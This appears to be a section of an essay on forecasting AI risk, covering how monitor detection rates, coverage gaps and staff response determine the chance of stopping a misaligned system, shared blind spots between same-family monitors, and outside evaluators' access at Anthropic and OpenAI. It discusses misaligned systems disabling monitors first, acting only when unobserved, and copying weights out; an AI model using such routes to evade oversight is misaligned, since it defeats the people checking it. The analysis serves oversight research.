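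Even if the cause was benign, the cases matter for estimates that multiply the chance of misbehaviour by the chance that a monitor misses it. That calculation is right only if the misbehaviour leaves the monitor intact. If a monitor has a 10% chance of missing a violation while it is running, but a quarter of serious violations involve disabling it first, it misses about a third of the serious ones (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 100% = 32.5%). EleutherAI's equations include a broader version of this effect, in which monitoring becomes less effective as uncooperative AI spreads.

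### From a detection rate to the chance of stopping an attempt

A monitor that catches 90% of attempts may remove more or less than 90% of the risk, depending on how many attempts there are, how many have to succeed, and whether the monitor's failures are independent. Suppose a misaligned system makes ten attempts at something dangerous.

| Monitor that catches 90% on average | Misses all ten attempts | Misses at least one |
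|---|---|---|
| Each miss is independent | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| It has a 10% chance of a blind spot covering all ten, and otherwise catches every one | 10% | 10% |

If a takeover needs all ten actions to go unnoticed, the independent monitor protects almost completely, and the monitor with the possible blind spot protects far less. If one unnoticed action is enough and the system can keep trying, the independent monitor fails about two times in three. To fail only 1% of the time, it would have to catch 99.9% of attempts.

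The response to a detection can matter more than a better monitor. If the attempts come one at a time and staff permanently shut the system down the first time they catch it, only the first attempt can succeed, and the 65% falls to 10%. If they retrain it and carry on, as Soares expects companies to do, much of that benefit disappears.

Anthropic (2025) drew a similar distinction in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4. The company thought its evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that would require a model to perform reliably and avoid detection for a long time, but less so about harms that a single action could cause. A slow takeover from inside a company would mostly be the first kind of harm, but copying a model's weights to an outside computer might need to succeed only once.

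There is some evidence that a monitor can share the failures of the model it checks. In a simulated security test by the UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the records that contained a violation. When it also saw the other model's full reasoning, it missed 51%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI did not explain the difference or say how many records were involved. The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. The figures show that a monitor's detection rate can depend on what it sees, but not that reasoning is useless, since reading it helped monitors find problems in other tests.

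Test results also have statistical limits. If a monitor catches all 100 attempts in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would have a 26% chance of missing at least one of ten independent real attempts. The test attempts may also be easier to catch than real ones, because a system that judges its chances well would act only when it expected to go unnoticed.

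A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. METR and Redwood Research estimated that only 75–94% of internal agent activity from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among Anthropic's disclosures an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons also did not run on about 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That gap concerned misuse, but it shows that a lapse can last for months even at a company that puts a good deal of effort into safeguards.

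If monitoring covers 85% of activity, catches 90% of the dangerous actions it covers, and staff respond in time to 60% of what it catches, the chance of stopping a given attempt is

0.85 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 46%

The 85% is roughly the middle of the range for OpenAI, and the other two numbers are invented. The response figure is the hardest to find, but the Hugging Face attack suggests that it can be low, because OpenAI noticed the attack only after it had ended.

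### What reviewers may see and publish

In its October review, METR could say little about coverage or response times because it had only Anthropic's own report to work from. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

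Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering material for METR found a set of transcripts that the company's first search for break-ins had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, beyond the three Anthropic had already reported. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which makes a large undiscovered batch of similar incidents unlikely. However, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of this search flagged, so any blind spot Claude has about its own behaviour would affect the result.

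Some outsiders doubt that six people are enough. In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said they would spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of material. John Strand, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but does accept access and free use of models.

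METR's published record is partial evidence against the charge, because METR has repeatedly told Anthropic in public that the company's evidence was inadequate. But METR also accepted the company's overall conclusion in each of the reviews described here, which may simply be because the risk was low each time. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that the risk is high and the company disagrees. Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it.

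Redactions limit what forecasters can learn even from thorough reviews. METR had extensive internal data and about 11 weeks to study how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Because METR was able to disclose this, readers know that important evidence is missing and can widen the range around an estimate rather than be too confident in it.

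OpenAI's first experiment was more restrictive. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into the company between 21 July and 11 August, and they found several flaws in its internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says the findings helped strengthen its production safeguards and that it has since fixed the flaws that affected them. The evaluators have not verified the fixes, so a forecaster should give the repaired system some extra credit, but less than if a retest had confirmed them.

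In November the company moved to a broader arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few months matters little if the company has already retired the model in question, but it could make a finding useless if the response window is only a year long. According to Exame, OpenAI also temporarily limited the UK institute's tools, asking it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Relying on OpenAI's models in this way would also increase the danger of shared blind spots.

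Reviewers depend on employees who will tell them where to look, so a recent dispute at OpenAI is relevant here. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

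Outsiders cannot settle who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to protect some secrets from its evaluators' other clients and contacts, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, treats the episode as one more sign of deep cultural problems at OpenAI. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If they are right, even fair dismissals could make other staff more reluctant to tell an evaluator about a weak safeguard. Forecasters should then be less reassured when evaluators report hearing of no weak safeguards.
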